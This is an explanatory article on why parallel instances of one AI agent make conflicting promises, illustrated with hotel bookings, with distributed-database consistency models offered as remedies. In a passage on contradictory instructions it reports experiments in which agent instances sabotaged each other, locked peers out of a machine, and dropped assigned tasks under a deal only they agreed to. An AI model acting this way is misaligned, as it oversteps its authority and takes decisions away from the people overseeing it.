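# Keeping Commitments Consistent Across Many Parallel Instances of One AI Agent

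## One agent running as many separate instances

An AI agent is a language model that a developer has given instructions and tools, so it can look things up and take actions as well as write text. An organisation that uses an agent to deal with customers usually runs many copies of it at once, one for each conversation. No copy has access to what the others have said unless someone builds a link between them. If the agent's job includes making promises, the organisation may be unable to keep all the promises its copies make. Engineers of distributed systems, in which several computers work on shared data, have studied a closely related problem for decades, and much of their theory applies here.

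A hotel group's booking agent might run as several hundred copies, or instances, on a busy evening. The group started with 10 rooms left for one night, and by eight o'clock it has sold nine. Two guests, Ana and Ben, open separate chats.

| Time | Instance talking to Ana | Instance talking to Ben | Rooms free in the booking system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20:00 | Looks up availability, gets "1" | | 1 |
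| 20:01 | | Looks up availability, gets "1" | 1 |
| 20:03 | Promises Ana the room if she pays by nine | | 1 |
| 20:04 | | Promises Ben the room if he pays by nine | 1 |
| 20:20 | Takes Ana's payment and books the room | | 0 |
| 20:25 | | Takes Ben's payment; the booking fails | 0 |

Each instance checked availability, got the right figure and made an offer consistent with it, so a supervisor who read either transcript alone would find nothing to correct. The problem came from how the two instances' steps interleaved.

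*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a conflict between two agents on a live cluster run by Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty version. Agent B had to set up a trial copy of one of those services, using whatever version the service was running. A listed the services before the trial copy existed. B read the faulty version 4.5 seconds into the run and built the copy from it at 6.1 seconds, and A made its repairs at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success. A's closing check listed the new copy, but A judged it to be outside the assigned incident, so the copy kept the faulty version and was ready to take live traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have ended up on the good version.

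### Instances and their contexts

An instance, here, is one running copy of the agent with its own conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper about which part of a language-model system counts as an individual, distinguishes the model from its physical instances, which run on particular hardware, and its virtual instances. A virtual instance is the model as it runs on a single conversation, wherever the computing happens. Hardware is a poor unit for thinking about promises because one chip can process several conversations in parallel and one conversation can move between machines. The conversation is a better unit because it holds the text from which the next reply is generated. Philosophers disagree about whether the individual survives when a provider switches a conversation to a different model halfway through, but the hotel can ignore that dispute because the new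 model continues from the same text, including any promises in it.

Instances of one agent share their weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds to text), their instructions and their tools. Each has its own context, which is all the text it can see: its instructions, its conversation and the results of its tool calls. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for running several instances of a coding agent side by side, describes this arrangement. Each new teammate loads the same project instructions, tool connections and skills as any other session, but it has its own context window and receives none of the lead instance's conversation history. Those teammates can send each other messages, but the hotel's instances cannot by default. Identical weights may well lead both of the hotel's instances to quote the same cancellation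 policy, but the weights contain no information about a room that another instance offered a minute ago.

Values also go out of date inside a context. Lyu and colleagues explain that developers build contexts to be append-only: each step adds text at the end and leaves the earlier text alone, partly so that the system can reuse earlier computation. If an agent looks up a quantity and gets the value v0, that value stays in its context as a fixed premise. When another agent changes the quantity to v1, the first one goes on reasoning from v0 until it looks again or the surrounding software notifies it. A stale read is a value that an instance relies on after the value has changed elsewhere. At 20:25, for example, the context of Ben's instance still contains the line saying that one room is free.

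### Commitments, and who owes them

An instance both describes things and makes promises to guests. Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, illustrates the difference with a stock quote, which can be a claim about the price or a promise to sell at that price. Likewise, "One room is left" is a claim, while "The room is yours if you pay by nine" is a promise. From here on, "commitment" refers only to promises.

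*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) had earlier described a commitment as a relation between a debtor, a creditor, a group whose norms apply to both, and a condition that the debtor must bring about. The 2008 paper omits the group and makes the promise explicitly conditional: C(r, u), from debtor x to creditor y, means that if r holds, x will bring about u. In Ana's case, the hotel group is the debtor, Ana is the creditor, the condition r is that she pays by nine, and the action u is giving her the room.

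Chat replies easily create commitments of this form. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to language-model agents, adding a time window and terms of release. Its standard example is a chatbot that answers "I will remind you tomorrow" although it will not run again until the user writes. The user leaves believing that the reminder is set. The hotel's problem is different, because Ana and Ben could each have been given a room when they were offered one.

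Singh's logic has a consistency rule that a debtor committed to u under condition r is not also committed to not-u under r. This rule doesn't catch the clash because it applies to one debtor and one creditor at a time, and the hotel's commitments to Ana and Ben each satisfy it. Detecting the clash requires a rule about all the commitments together, such as "never more than 10 rooms sold". Computer scientists call such a rule an invariant. If Ben never pays, the hotel owes him nothing and the conflict stays hidden, so a badly designed deployment can probably look healthy for quite a while.

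The debtor is the hotel group, even though the instance that made the promise may have stopped running minutes later. The law has not settled whether many copies of a model make up one agent or several. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) open *How to Count AIs* with a household assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. They separate "thin" identity, which ties each AI action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. They think the law will need both, because penalties on humans will not always be enough to restrain the systems. For keeping promises, though, thin identity matters more, because Ana wants a room from the hotel and doesn't care which instance she spoke to. Singh had already allowed for this by treating a named group as an agent in its own right, which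 keeps its identity as its members change.

The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal's small-claims ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) supports the same conclusion. Jake Moffatt booked flights after a grandmother's death, relying on the airline's chatbot, which said that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page on the same website ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held the airline responsible for everything on its site, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. It awarded $812.02 in total. The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless and inaccurate statement, so the case does not settle when a chatbot's promise binds like a contract. The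 conflict was also between a chatbot and a web page, not between two instances, but the tribunal's reasoning suggests that customers should not have to work out which instance is right either.

### Four kinds of contradiction

Ana and Ben's case is an example of overselling a shared quantity. Each sale is valid on its own, but the eleventh breaks the rule. Limits on money can be broken in the same way. The hotel group allows each guest at most $100 in guest credits, its term for compensation for a problem. If one chat promises a guest $60 for noise and another promises the same guest $60 for a cold shower, the group owes $120, even though neither transcript contains a figure above the cap.

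Instances can also give one exclusive thing to two parties. Suppose the group has promised a law firm sole use of its meeting room on Friday, and another instance lets a software company use it for an hour at lunchtime, when the lawyers will be out. Counting rooms does not help much with this conflict. Ana will accept any of the ten rooms, so the hotel can move guests around, but the law firm was promised that nobody else would use this particular room, and offering the lawyers an equally good one would not keep that promise.

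Two instances can contradict each other by telling one person different things, even when nothing is in short supply. For example, a guest reports broken air conditioning in the evening, and one instance promises an $80 credit. In the morning the guest asks when it will arrive, and another instance replies that the credit for that fault is $40. Both amounts are under the cap and the group could easily pay either, but the same guest was told both. Moffatt's complaint was of this type, which is also the type that Singh's one-creditor rule comes closest to catching.

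The remaining kind involves only one promise. During a rail strike, a manager authorises the agent to waive cancellation fees, then withdraws the authorisation at 6:00 pm. An instance that read the authorisation at 5:50 promises a guest a waiver at 6:10. No other instance has contradicted the promise, but it relies on a decision the manager has revoked. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe the same hazard in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that carry information from one session to the next. Their example is a stored credential that still grants access long after the user meant it to lapse. They treat permissions and open commitments as state that needs its own rules, alongside ordinary memories. In the 435 works they coded, researchers had concentrated more on accumulating and retrieving such state than on governing it or giving it up.

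The four are worth distinguishing because they need different protection. Distributed-systems theory defines a range of consistency guarantees, some of which add much less delay than others. Using the strongest one everywhere would slow down many harmless conversations.

### Instances compared with database replicas

A replica is one of several copies of the same data, kept on different machines so that the system can survive a breakdown or answer faster. A read fetches a value and a write changes one. Lyu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of write. A blind write sets a value regardless of the previous one, like changing the room rate to $150, so repeating it is harmless. A read-modify-write depends on the previous value, like taking one room off the count, so doing it twice removes two rooms. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that should take effect as a unit, such as checking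 that a room is free, taking the payment and reducing the count. A partition is a failure that stops some parts of a system from exchanging messages with others. Coordination is communication that an instance or replica must wait for before it may act.

*Building on Quicksand* (Helland and Campbell, 2009) describes a database problem similar to Ana and Ben's. A primary machine confirms a customer's request before sending a record of it to a backup in another data centre. If the primary fails in between, the backup takes over without any record of the confirmed request. Making the primary wait until the backup has the record would close this gap, but that wait is a form of coordination, and most operators find the delay unacceptable. They tolerate a small chance of losing recent work instead. The gap is wider between agent instances, because no record passes from Ana's instance to Ben's even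 when everything is working, whereas the database gap does harm only if a machine fails at the wrong moment.

The comparison holds rather well structurally. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties that groups of language-model agents share with networked computers: each works from local information, they exchange messages, they run at the same time, and they can fail. In the paper's coding experiments, teams that decided for themselves how to divide the work ran into consistency conflicts, as the theory predicts. Those teams had at most five agents, all cooperating. The hotel's instances are more isolated and affect each other only through shared records such as the booking system.

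The comparison is weaker for failures. Helland and Campbell assume that a component either works correctly or stops, but an instance that has misread the cancellation policy keeps sending fluent, incorrect replies. Mieczkowski and colleagues note this difference, and also that agents communicate in natural language, which leaves room for interpretation. A database stores a booking as a row with a date and a room number, but if an instance writes "We'll sort something out for you", somebody has to decide whether that is a commitment.

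A larger difference is how long transactions last. Database transactions typically take milliseconds, while Lyu and colleagues say an agent's take seconds to minutes, with some tasks running for hours or even days. Suppose rooms sell at random, on average one every ten minutes. The chance of a sale is about 1 in 120,000 during a five-millisecond transaction and about 39% during a five-minute conversation. Agents also read broadly. To answer one question, an instance may load a week's availability, the rate sheet and the whole policy page, any of which can change while it works. A database query specifies which rows to read, but nobody can list in advance which lines of that material a reply will depend on.

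A database can abort a transaction and restore the old values before anyone outside has seen the new ones, but many of an agent's actions take effect as soon as it performs them. Lyu and colleagues pair each write with a prepared inverse that can restore, say, an earlier configuration, but no inverse exists for a message Ben has already read. He may already have turned down a room somewhere else. The hotel can cancel on him, apologise and offer a guest credit, but these are further acts towards Ben and don't undo the first. Singh complained in 1999 that distributed databases treat commitments as irrevocable, and held that the terms for revoking a promise matter as much as the terms for keeping it.

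## What identical instances agree on without communicating

Database replicas share data, but instances of one agent also share the weights and instructions that determine how they decide. The hotel's instances can therefore make some decisions without coordinating, because each can work out what the others would say. Suppose the written policy is that guests who cancel by 6 pm on the day before arrival pay nothing and those who cancel later pay for one night. An instance needs only the policy, the booking and the time of the cancellation, and any other instance with the same information should reach the same answer.

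### Decisions that follow from a policy and one case

If every instance applies the same rule to the same policy, two instances given the same facts will reach the same decision without exchanging a message. The manager in effect coordinated them in advance by writing the policy and having the developer copy it into every instance's instructions. This is a simple way to prevent contradictions like the two different guest credits quoted for the broken air conditioning, because the manager can put the amount in the policy.

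Identical instances can't reliably agree about the last room without communicating, because neither the policy nor Ben's case shows what another instance has just told Ana. The $100 cap has the same problem, since a policy can set the credit for a cold shower but can't show how much other instances have already promised the same guest.

The policy also has to leave little to discretion. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants with simulated users, includes customer-service cases with a written policy. In a pilot, whether the customer was pushy or polite changed the outcome only when the policy let the agent offer to pass a refused case to a manager. This fits the argument, but the evidence is thin because the pilot used only one model.

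Instances can sometimes agree without a written rule. People who must match a stranger's choice without talking tend to pick whatever stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on such games. The models often did as well as people or better, and models from the same family matched each other more often than mixed groups did. But they did much worse on some questions. Asked to coordinate on one of champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, two randomly chosen people matched about 87% of the time and two model answers about 54%. People mostly chose money, while the models' most frequent choice was chocolate. Models also tended to fall back on the first option listed, which works only if both see the list in the same order, and longer reasoning did not help. A hotel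 that leaves its instances to converge on a "reasonable" credit is relying on this sort of agreement, when it could specify the amount in writing.

Instances can also agree on a wrong answer. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) tested two automatic checkers on 108 constructed policy situations, running each checker three times on every situation. The checker with the more consistent verdicts matched the written rule less often. If every hotel instance takes "6 pm" to mean the guest's local time when the manager meant the hotel's, they will all use the same wrong time for every overseas guest.

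### Variation between runs

Instances do not apply an identical f. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every candidate token, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Suppose each instance independently gives the standard answer to some question with probability 0.98. The chance that all 50 instances give it is 0.98^50, or about 36%. A guest who asks twice gets the standard answer both times about 96% of the time, so a manager who spot-checks a few pairs of chats may see nothing wrong, even though on average one guest in 50 gets a different answer.

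How much agents vary depends on what one compares. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks with ordinary random sampling. The order in which an agent called its tools was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The values it passed to those tools varied more, with a similarity of 0.69, and the final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Different wording is harmless if the promise is the same. Yagubyan also found that variation in the values did not predict failure, but many of those values were search phrases and date formats. If the value is the size of a guest credit, different values mean contradictory promises. The similarity of values was 0.52 for vague requests and 0.72 for clearly specified tasks, a bigger effect than the choice of model.

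Developers can usually set a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token, but replies to the same prompt can still differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports a test in which one large open model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different replies. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there.

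The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on the batch's size. The reply to Ana can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, although none of their text reaches her conversation.

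These differences are tiny and matter only when two candidate tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The top choice changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, all among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading candidates had nearly equal scores. This suggests that the effect is unlikely to change the decision on a clear-cut cancellation but could change it on a borderline request for goodwill. Long replies also contain many such near-ties, and one early change can alter everything after it.

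Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the server add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, it got 1,000 identical replies, but a standard workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a later version that was about 34% slower on average.

The hotel needs the same decision for the same facts, however the guest words them. Identical output for identical input would help little, because no two guests type the same conversation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested both properties on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. One of their two sets of tasks simulates customer service, with refunds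 and changed bookings. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04. All the models scored low, and the newest did not reliably score higher. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning also changed the results, much more for some models than for others.

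If a rule is precise enough to program, the hotel can avoid most of this by having an ordinary function calculate the cancellation fee from the booking and the time. The instance can then quote the result. It may still enter the wrong date or fail to call the function, but it no longer has to work out the fee itself in every chat.

### Mixed versions during a rollout

Everything so far assumes that the instances have the same instructions and the same model. Developers often release a new version gradually, starting with a small share of conversations to catch faults early. During the rollout, p and f both differ between instances. Suppose the old instructions allow free cancellation until 6 pm and the new ones only until noon. If 20% of conversations go at random to the new version, a guest who opens two chats has a 32% chance (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) of getting one of each. When half of conversations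 go to the new version, the chance is 50%.

Changes that seem to affect only tone can have the same effect. *DRIP-R* (2026) tested agents on retail returns for which the policy was ambiguous, and varied the personality their instructions gave them. With every model, agents told to be direct refused the most requests and agents told to be very helpful refused the fewest. A developer who rewrites the greeting to sound warmer may therefore also change how often the agent refuses refunds.

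The hotel may not even know a rollout is under way. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may put a new version of a model behind an unchanged name, and mentions a "system fingerprint" that OpenAI returns with its replies to help customers track such changes. For its own releases, the hotel can keep each guest on one version. This prevents contradictions within one guest's chats, but two guests who compare answers may still find one. For changes of policy, the hotel can tie the rule to the booking, so that the noon deadline applies only to rooms booked from 1 March. Both versions can then contain both rules, and the booking date in x determines which rule applies.

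### When copies must choose differently

In some tasks, instances conflict because they are similar. Suppose several rooms are free and each instance must assign one to its booking. If they are told to choose the best free room, two instances looking at the same list will both choose room 501. Better instructions don't help as long as every instance gets the same ones.

In 1980, Dana Angluin showed that identical deterministic processors cannot elect a leader in a symmetric network, meaning one in which every position looks like every other. To elect a leader, the processors must reach a state in which exactly one of them is the leader and the rest know that they are not. *Leader Election*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives a short proof for processors arranged in a ring and working in rounds. All of them start in the same state. In each round they send and receive the same messages and do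 the same calculation, so they finish in the same state. By induction, this holds after any number of rounds. If one processor ever declares itself leader, all the others do so at the same time.

The processors in this proof can send as many messages as they like, but they still need some difference between them. There are two standard ways to supply one, and the first is random choice. Two instances that pick at random from ten rooms will clash 10% of the time, but with five instances the chance of at least one clash is about 70%. Drawing identifiers from a much larger range and letting the lowest go first works better. If 300 instances each draw a random 64-bit number, the chance that any two match is about one in 400 trillion. Errors are harder to avoid when the channel between the users is unreliable. In *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels*, Zhang, Combes and Yang (2026) derive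 a lower limit on the error rate of any protocol that treats all users alike, including randomised ones.

The other way is for something outside the group to assign the identifiers. For example, the server can number the instances 1, 2, 3 as it starts them. Instance 3 can then take the third room on the list without asking anyone, and the instances can use the same numbers to divide a quantity into shares. Instances still need to exchange messages to compare identifiers during the task, but the comparison now selects one of them because their identifiers differ.

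The hotel's instances are not perfectly identical or deterministic, since their conversations differ and their software samples at random, but symmetry can still cause trouble. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested agents on the dining philosophers problem, in which five agents sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at once, nobody can eat. When all five acted simultaneously, deadlock rates ranged from 25% of runs for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for agents that moved at random. For Gemini, one round of messages before each move made almost no difference, at 87%. Telling even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left eliminated deadlock in all 20 runs, as did telling the agents to vary their timing at random. Twenty runs cannot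 rule out an occasional failure, but the difference from 90% is large.

*Three Bobs, One Bug Fix* (Bob, 2026) describes a case in which similarity between instances both helped and hurt within the same half-hour. Bob is an AI agent that runs in parallel sessions, and three of those sessions independently set out to remove duplicate ID numbers from a list. They wrote the same checking function, character for character, which is some evidence that the function was sound. But two of them also gave the same new number, 251, to different entries, creating another duplicate, which the check then caught. Bob blames the lack of any way to claim a task before starting it. Anthropic engineers have used such a system with parallel coding agents. Each agent writes a small file naming its task, and if two try to claim the same one, the version-control system makes the second choose another.

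### Anthropic's swarm experiments

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) contains the largest set of examples. In one experiment, swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. In an early version, all the agents started at the same time, and 18 of 30 created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) named "mvp-game-loop", though nobody had suggested the name. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a swarm to have each member make something impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program, although they could have messaged each other to choose different ones.

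Identical reactions did more damage where a resource was limited. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with finite capacity and gave them no other means of coordinating. The agents wrote programs that asked for a slot about 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs. Retrying sooner makes sense for one agent but is ruinous when every agent does it. The hotel could face a small version of this problem if its booking system slowed down and several hundred instances retried together, which is a good reason to make each one wait a random interval before retrying.

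Model generations differed in how they handled shared work. Anthropic measured how many proposed changes the swarm merged into the main code, and how much each agent worked in files that others had mostly written. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked in the same files but merged little. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 proposals and closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively heavy file sharing. Giving agents set roles or a chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, so a high merge rate didn't mean good work. Keeping to separate files does prevent conflicts, but the hotel's instances can't divide their work that way because they all serve the same hotel.

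Identical agents can come to behave differently if they have a way to communicate and enough time. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and a forum for sharing results. The agents came to specialise in different types of flaw. When they ran on Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, only 12 of which overlapped with the 21 that separate agents had found in a smaller search of assigned locations. Anthropic also expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because their contexts will differ. The hotel's chats probably do vary more, but less so when a storm cancels every flight and 200 guests ask for the same thing.

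### Instructions that contradict each other

In another experiment, instances of the same model had incompatible tasks. Anthropic asked three of them to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. Over four hours, instances of every model tested came to treat the others as deliberate saboteurs. They interfered with each other's work, in some runs by shutting the others out of the machine. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one instance had won by force. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

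No final state of the program could satisfy all three instructions, so a better database would not have prevented this conflict. Even if every instance had seen every change immediately and in the same order, each would still have had an instruction to put its own version back after another replaced it. Consistency guarantees govern what a reader sees and the order in which changes take effect, so they can prevent conflicts that arise because one instance doesn't know what another has done.

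The hotel would have the same problem if the sales manager told some instances to sell the last room tonight and the maintenance manager told others to keep it empty for repairs. The booking system can record both instructions, but it can't settle which one applies unless somebody has decided which manager has the final say. Without such a rule, an instance that notices the clash should stop and ask a person, as some of Anthropic's did. In several runs with Mythos 5, the instances instead held a speed contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their tasks. This was orderly, but the instances abandoned two of the three instructions under a deal that only they had agreed to.

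## Matching each kind of contradiction to a consistency guarantee

Most of the hotel's contradictions arise because one instance doesn't know what another has promised. The obvious remedy is a ledger, a shared, authoritative record of commitments kept outside every instance's context. Each instance writes its promises there and checks it before making new ones. How well this works depends on what the ledger's database guarantees when several instances read and write at about the same time. Suppose the hotel group keeps one copy of the ledger in London and another in Singapore, and each instance uses the nearer one.

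Jepsen's *Consistency Models*, a guide from a group that tests distributed databases, defines a consistency model as a set of permitted histories. A history lists the operations that took place and when each started and finished. A stronger model permits fewer histories, so fewer contradictions can occur.

The consistency models form two hierarchies. One covers single operations on a single record and rises through causal consistency to linearizability. The other covers transactions on several records and rises through snapshot isolation to serializability. Only strict serializability combines the guarantees of both. A hotel that moves from causal consistency to serializability therefore gains some protection and may also lose some.

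### Eventual consistency

Eventual consistency means that all copies of a record eventually agree if updates stop. Terry, Demers and colleagues (1994), in *Session Guarantees for Weakly Consistent Replicated Data*, say this requires every write to eventually reach every server, and all servers to apply writes in the same order wherever the order matters. Until the copies agree, there is no limit on how old a value may be, as Viotti and Vukolić (2015) point out in *Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems*, a survey of more than 50 consistency models.

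Suppose Carla, the guest with the broken air conditioning, gets both answers on the same evening. At 21:00 a London instance promises her an $80 guest credit and writes it to the London copy. Her connection drops, and at 21:05 she starts a new chat that goes to a Singapore instance. The Singapore copy doesn't have the credit yet, so this instance promises her $40. At 21:10 the copies exchange updates, and from then on every instance reads the same data.

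Eventual consistency prevents a lasting split, in which London would keep reading $80 and Singapore $40 for the rest of Carla's stay. It does not prevent what happened at 21:05. If the ledger has one field for this credit and the later write wins, both copies will settle on $40, even though Carla's chat history still shows the $80 offer.

### Session guarantees

Terry and colleagues were designing storage for mobile computers that were often offline. They wanted each application to see data consistent with its own past actions, even if it used a different server each time. They proposed four guarantees for a session, which they defined as the sequence of reads and writes an application makes while it runs.

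| Guarantee | Requirement | Hotel example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read Your Writes | A read reflects every earlier write in the session | Carla's $80 credit appears at the next look-up |
| Monotonic Reads | A later read never reflects less than an earlier one | A credit that appeared once doesn't vanish on a second look |
| Writes Follow Reads | In every copy, a write comes after the writes the session had read before making it | A correction to a credit never arrives before the credit |
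| Monotonic Writes | In every copy, the session's writes take effect in the order it made them | A revised offer replaces the old one everywhere |

To provide these guarantees, the database gives every write an identifier. A component called the session manager keeps one list of the writes the session has made and another of the writes whose effects the session has read. Before a read, the manager checks that the server already holds everything on the relevant list, and tries another server if it doesn't. If no server qualifies, the manager reports that it can't provide the guarantee. An instance that gets this report can at least tell the guest that her record may be incomplete.

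For the hotel, a lot depends on whose session it is. If each instance has its own, Carla's promise from the evening belongs to a session that has ended, and the instance that greets her in the morning starts with empty lists. Terry and colleagues describe a similar problem in Grapevine, an early distributed mail system. Users who had just changed their password sometimes had the new one rejected because the login program had contacted a server that hadn't received it yet. Their solution was to give each user one session that lasted as long as the account.

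The hotel can do the same with one session per guest. Carla's $80 goes on her list at 21:00. When a Singapore instance requests her record at 08:00, the session manager finds that the Singapore copy lacks that write and sends the read to London. The returning guest gets a consistent answer, provided the hotel recognises her and the first instance recorded its promise.

This doesn't help Ana and Ben, because they are different guests with different sessions. Terry and colleagues say that their guarantees don't make concurrent activities serializable. Even one guest can exceed her $100 cap if she has two chats open, because both instances can read a total of $0 before either writes a credit.

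### Causal consistency

Under causal consistency, anyone who sees an update also sees the updates it depended on. An operation depends on earlier operations in the same session, on any write whose value it read, and on everything those operations depend on. All copies must apply dependent writes in the same order but may apply unrelated writes in different orders. Viotti and Vukolić cite a proof that causal consistency includes all four session guarantees.

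Suppose the law firm gives up its meeting room at 14:00 and a member of staff records the release in London. At 14:05 a London instance reads the release and books the room for the software company. If the booking reaches Singapore before the release, an instance there will find two firms booked into one room and may cancel the wrong booking. Causal consistency prevents this because the booking depended on the release, so no instance can see the booking without also seeing the release.

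Suppose the room is free the following Monday, and at 15:00 the London instance gives it to one firm while the Singapore instance gives it to another. Neither write depended on the other, so causal consistency permits both. Some systems add a rule that makes all copies pick the same winner, but an instance has already promised the room to the losing firm.

### Snapshot isolation, lost updates and write skew

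Preventing conflicts between simultaneous decisions usually requires transactions. The simplest such conflict is the lost update. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) gives an example in which two transactions both read the value 100. One adds 20 and writes 120. The other then adds 30 to the 100 it read earlier and writes 130, so the first addition is lost.

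The hotel can lose a guest's credit in the same way. Here the ledger holds one running total per guest, and this guest already has a $20 credit from an earlier problem.

| Time | First instance | Second instance | Total in the ledger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21:00 | Reads $20 | | $20 |
| 21:01 | | Reads $20 | $20 |
| 21:02 | | Promises $40 more, writes $60 | $60 |
| 21:03 | Promises $30 more, writes $50 | | $50 |

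The guest now holds promises worth $90, but the ledger shows $50. A third instance would conclude that it could offer another $50, bringing the real total to $140.

Under snapshot isolation, each transaction reads from a snapshot of the data taken when the transaction started. When the transaction tries to commit (make its changes permanent), the database aborts it if another transaction has changed any of the same records since the snapshot. Berenson and colleagues call this rule "first-committer-wins". Under this rule, the database would abort the first instance's transaction at 21:03. On a second attempt, that instance would read $60, add $30 and correctly write $90.

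The rule protects only what happens inside one transaction. If an instance reads the total in one transaction, chats for five minutes and writes the new total in another, the database finds no conflict, and any update another instance made in between is lost. The same limit applies to serializability and strict serializability, and agents can easily run into it because they think for so long between reading and writing.

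Snapshot isolation also permits write skew, in which two decisions that are each valid on their own data jointly break a rule. Suppose the ledger has a separate record for each complaint, x for noise and y for the cold shower, and x + y must not exceed $100. Both start at zero. In the usual shorthand, r1[x] means that transaction 1 reads x, w1[x] that it writes x and c1 that it commits. The trouble comes from this history:

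r1[x] r1[y] r2[x] r2[y] w1[x] w2[y] c1 c2

Both instances read the noise credit and the shower credit as $0. One sets the noise credit to $60 and the other sets the shower credit to $60. Because they wrote to different records, first-committer-wins allows both writes, and the guest is owed $120. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) uses the same sequence to show a constraint failing. In Berenson and colleagues' version, a set of tasks may total at most eight hours and currently totals seven. Two transactions each add a one-hour task, and the total becomes nine. The meeting room could be double-booked in the same way if the law firm's sole use on Friday and the software company's lunch hour are separate entries.

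The layout of the records therefore matters as much as the guarantee. If each guest has one running total, both instances must write to the same record, and snapshot isolation enforces the cap. Brooker, van der Merwe and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach in *Aurora DSQL*, which describes an Amazon database that offers only snapshot isolation, combined with real-time ordering. They acknowledge that write skew limits the business rules a transaction can enforce, but say customers work around this by designing tables so that any violation forces two transactions to write to the same record.

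They stopped short of serializability because it would also require aborts when one transaction has merely read something that another changed, and reads are far more common than writes. They add that few customers of Aurora, Amazon's older database, choose serializability in production. Most use a level called repeatable read, and some use read committed, which according to Berenson and colleagues allows even the lost update. This is a vendor's impression, given without figures, but it suggests that a hotel shouldn't assume its booking system already provides the stronger guarantee.

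### Serializability

Serializability requires concurrent transactions to have the same result as running them one at a time in some order. Write skew violates this requirement. If the noise and shower transactions had run one at a time, in either order, the second would have read $60. Both read zero, so a serializable database must abort one of them. The instance that retries finds $60 already promised and can offer at most $40, however the ledger arranges its records.

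However, the order need not match real time. Suppose that at 18:00 the manager withdraws the authority to waive cancellation fees, and at 18:10 an instance starts a transaction, reads "authorised" and records a waiver. This is serializable, because the result is the same as if the instance had gone first. Jepsen's *Serializability* notes that a database could formally satisfy the definition by answering every read as if nobody had ever written anything. Most real databases don't reorder transactions this freely.

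Serializability also doesn't include the session guarantees. A process can fail to see its own earlier write if the write was in a different transaction, and Jepsen's *Snapshot Isolation* says the same about the general form of snapshot isolation. A hotel that adopted a serializable database to protect the $100 cap could therefore still tell Carla in the morning that it has no record of her credit. To prevent this, it also needs the session guarantee or real-time ordering.

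### News that guests carry between instances

Carla's husband can cause a similar problem without any transaction. At 21:00 the London instance promises her $80, and she tells him about it. At 21:03 he opens a chat on his own phone, under his own account, to ask when the money will arrive. The Singapore instance reads a copy that doesn't yet include the promise and tells him there is no credit.

Causal consistency allows this answer, even though the promise prompted the husband's question. The database tracks dependencies only through reads, writes and sessions, and he heard about the promise in a hotel room, where the database couldn't record it. Giving each guest one session doesn't help, because he and Carla would have separate sessions.

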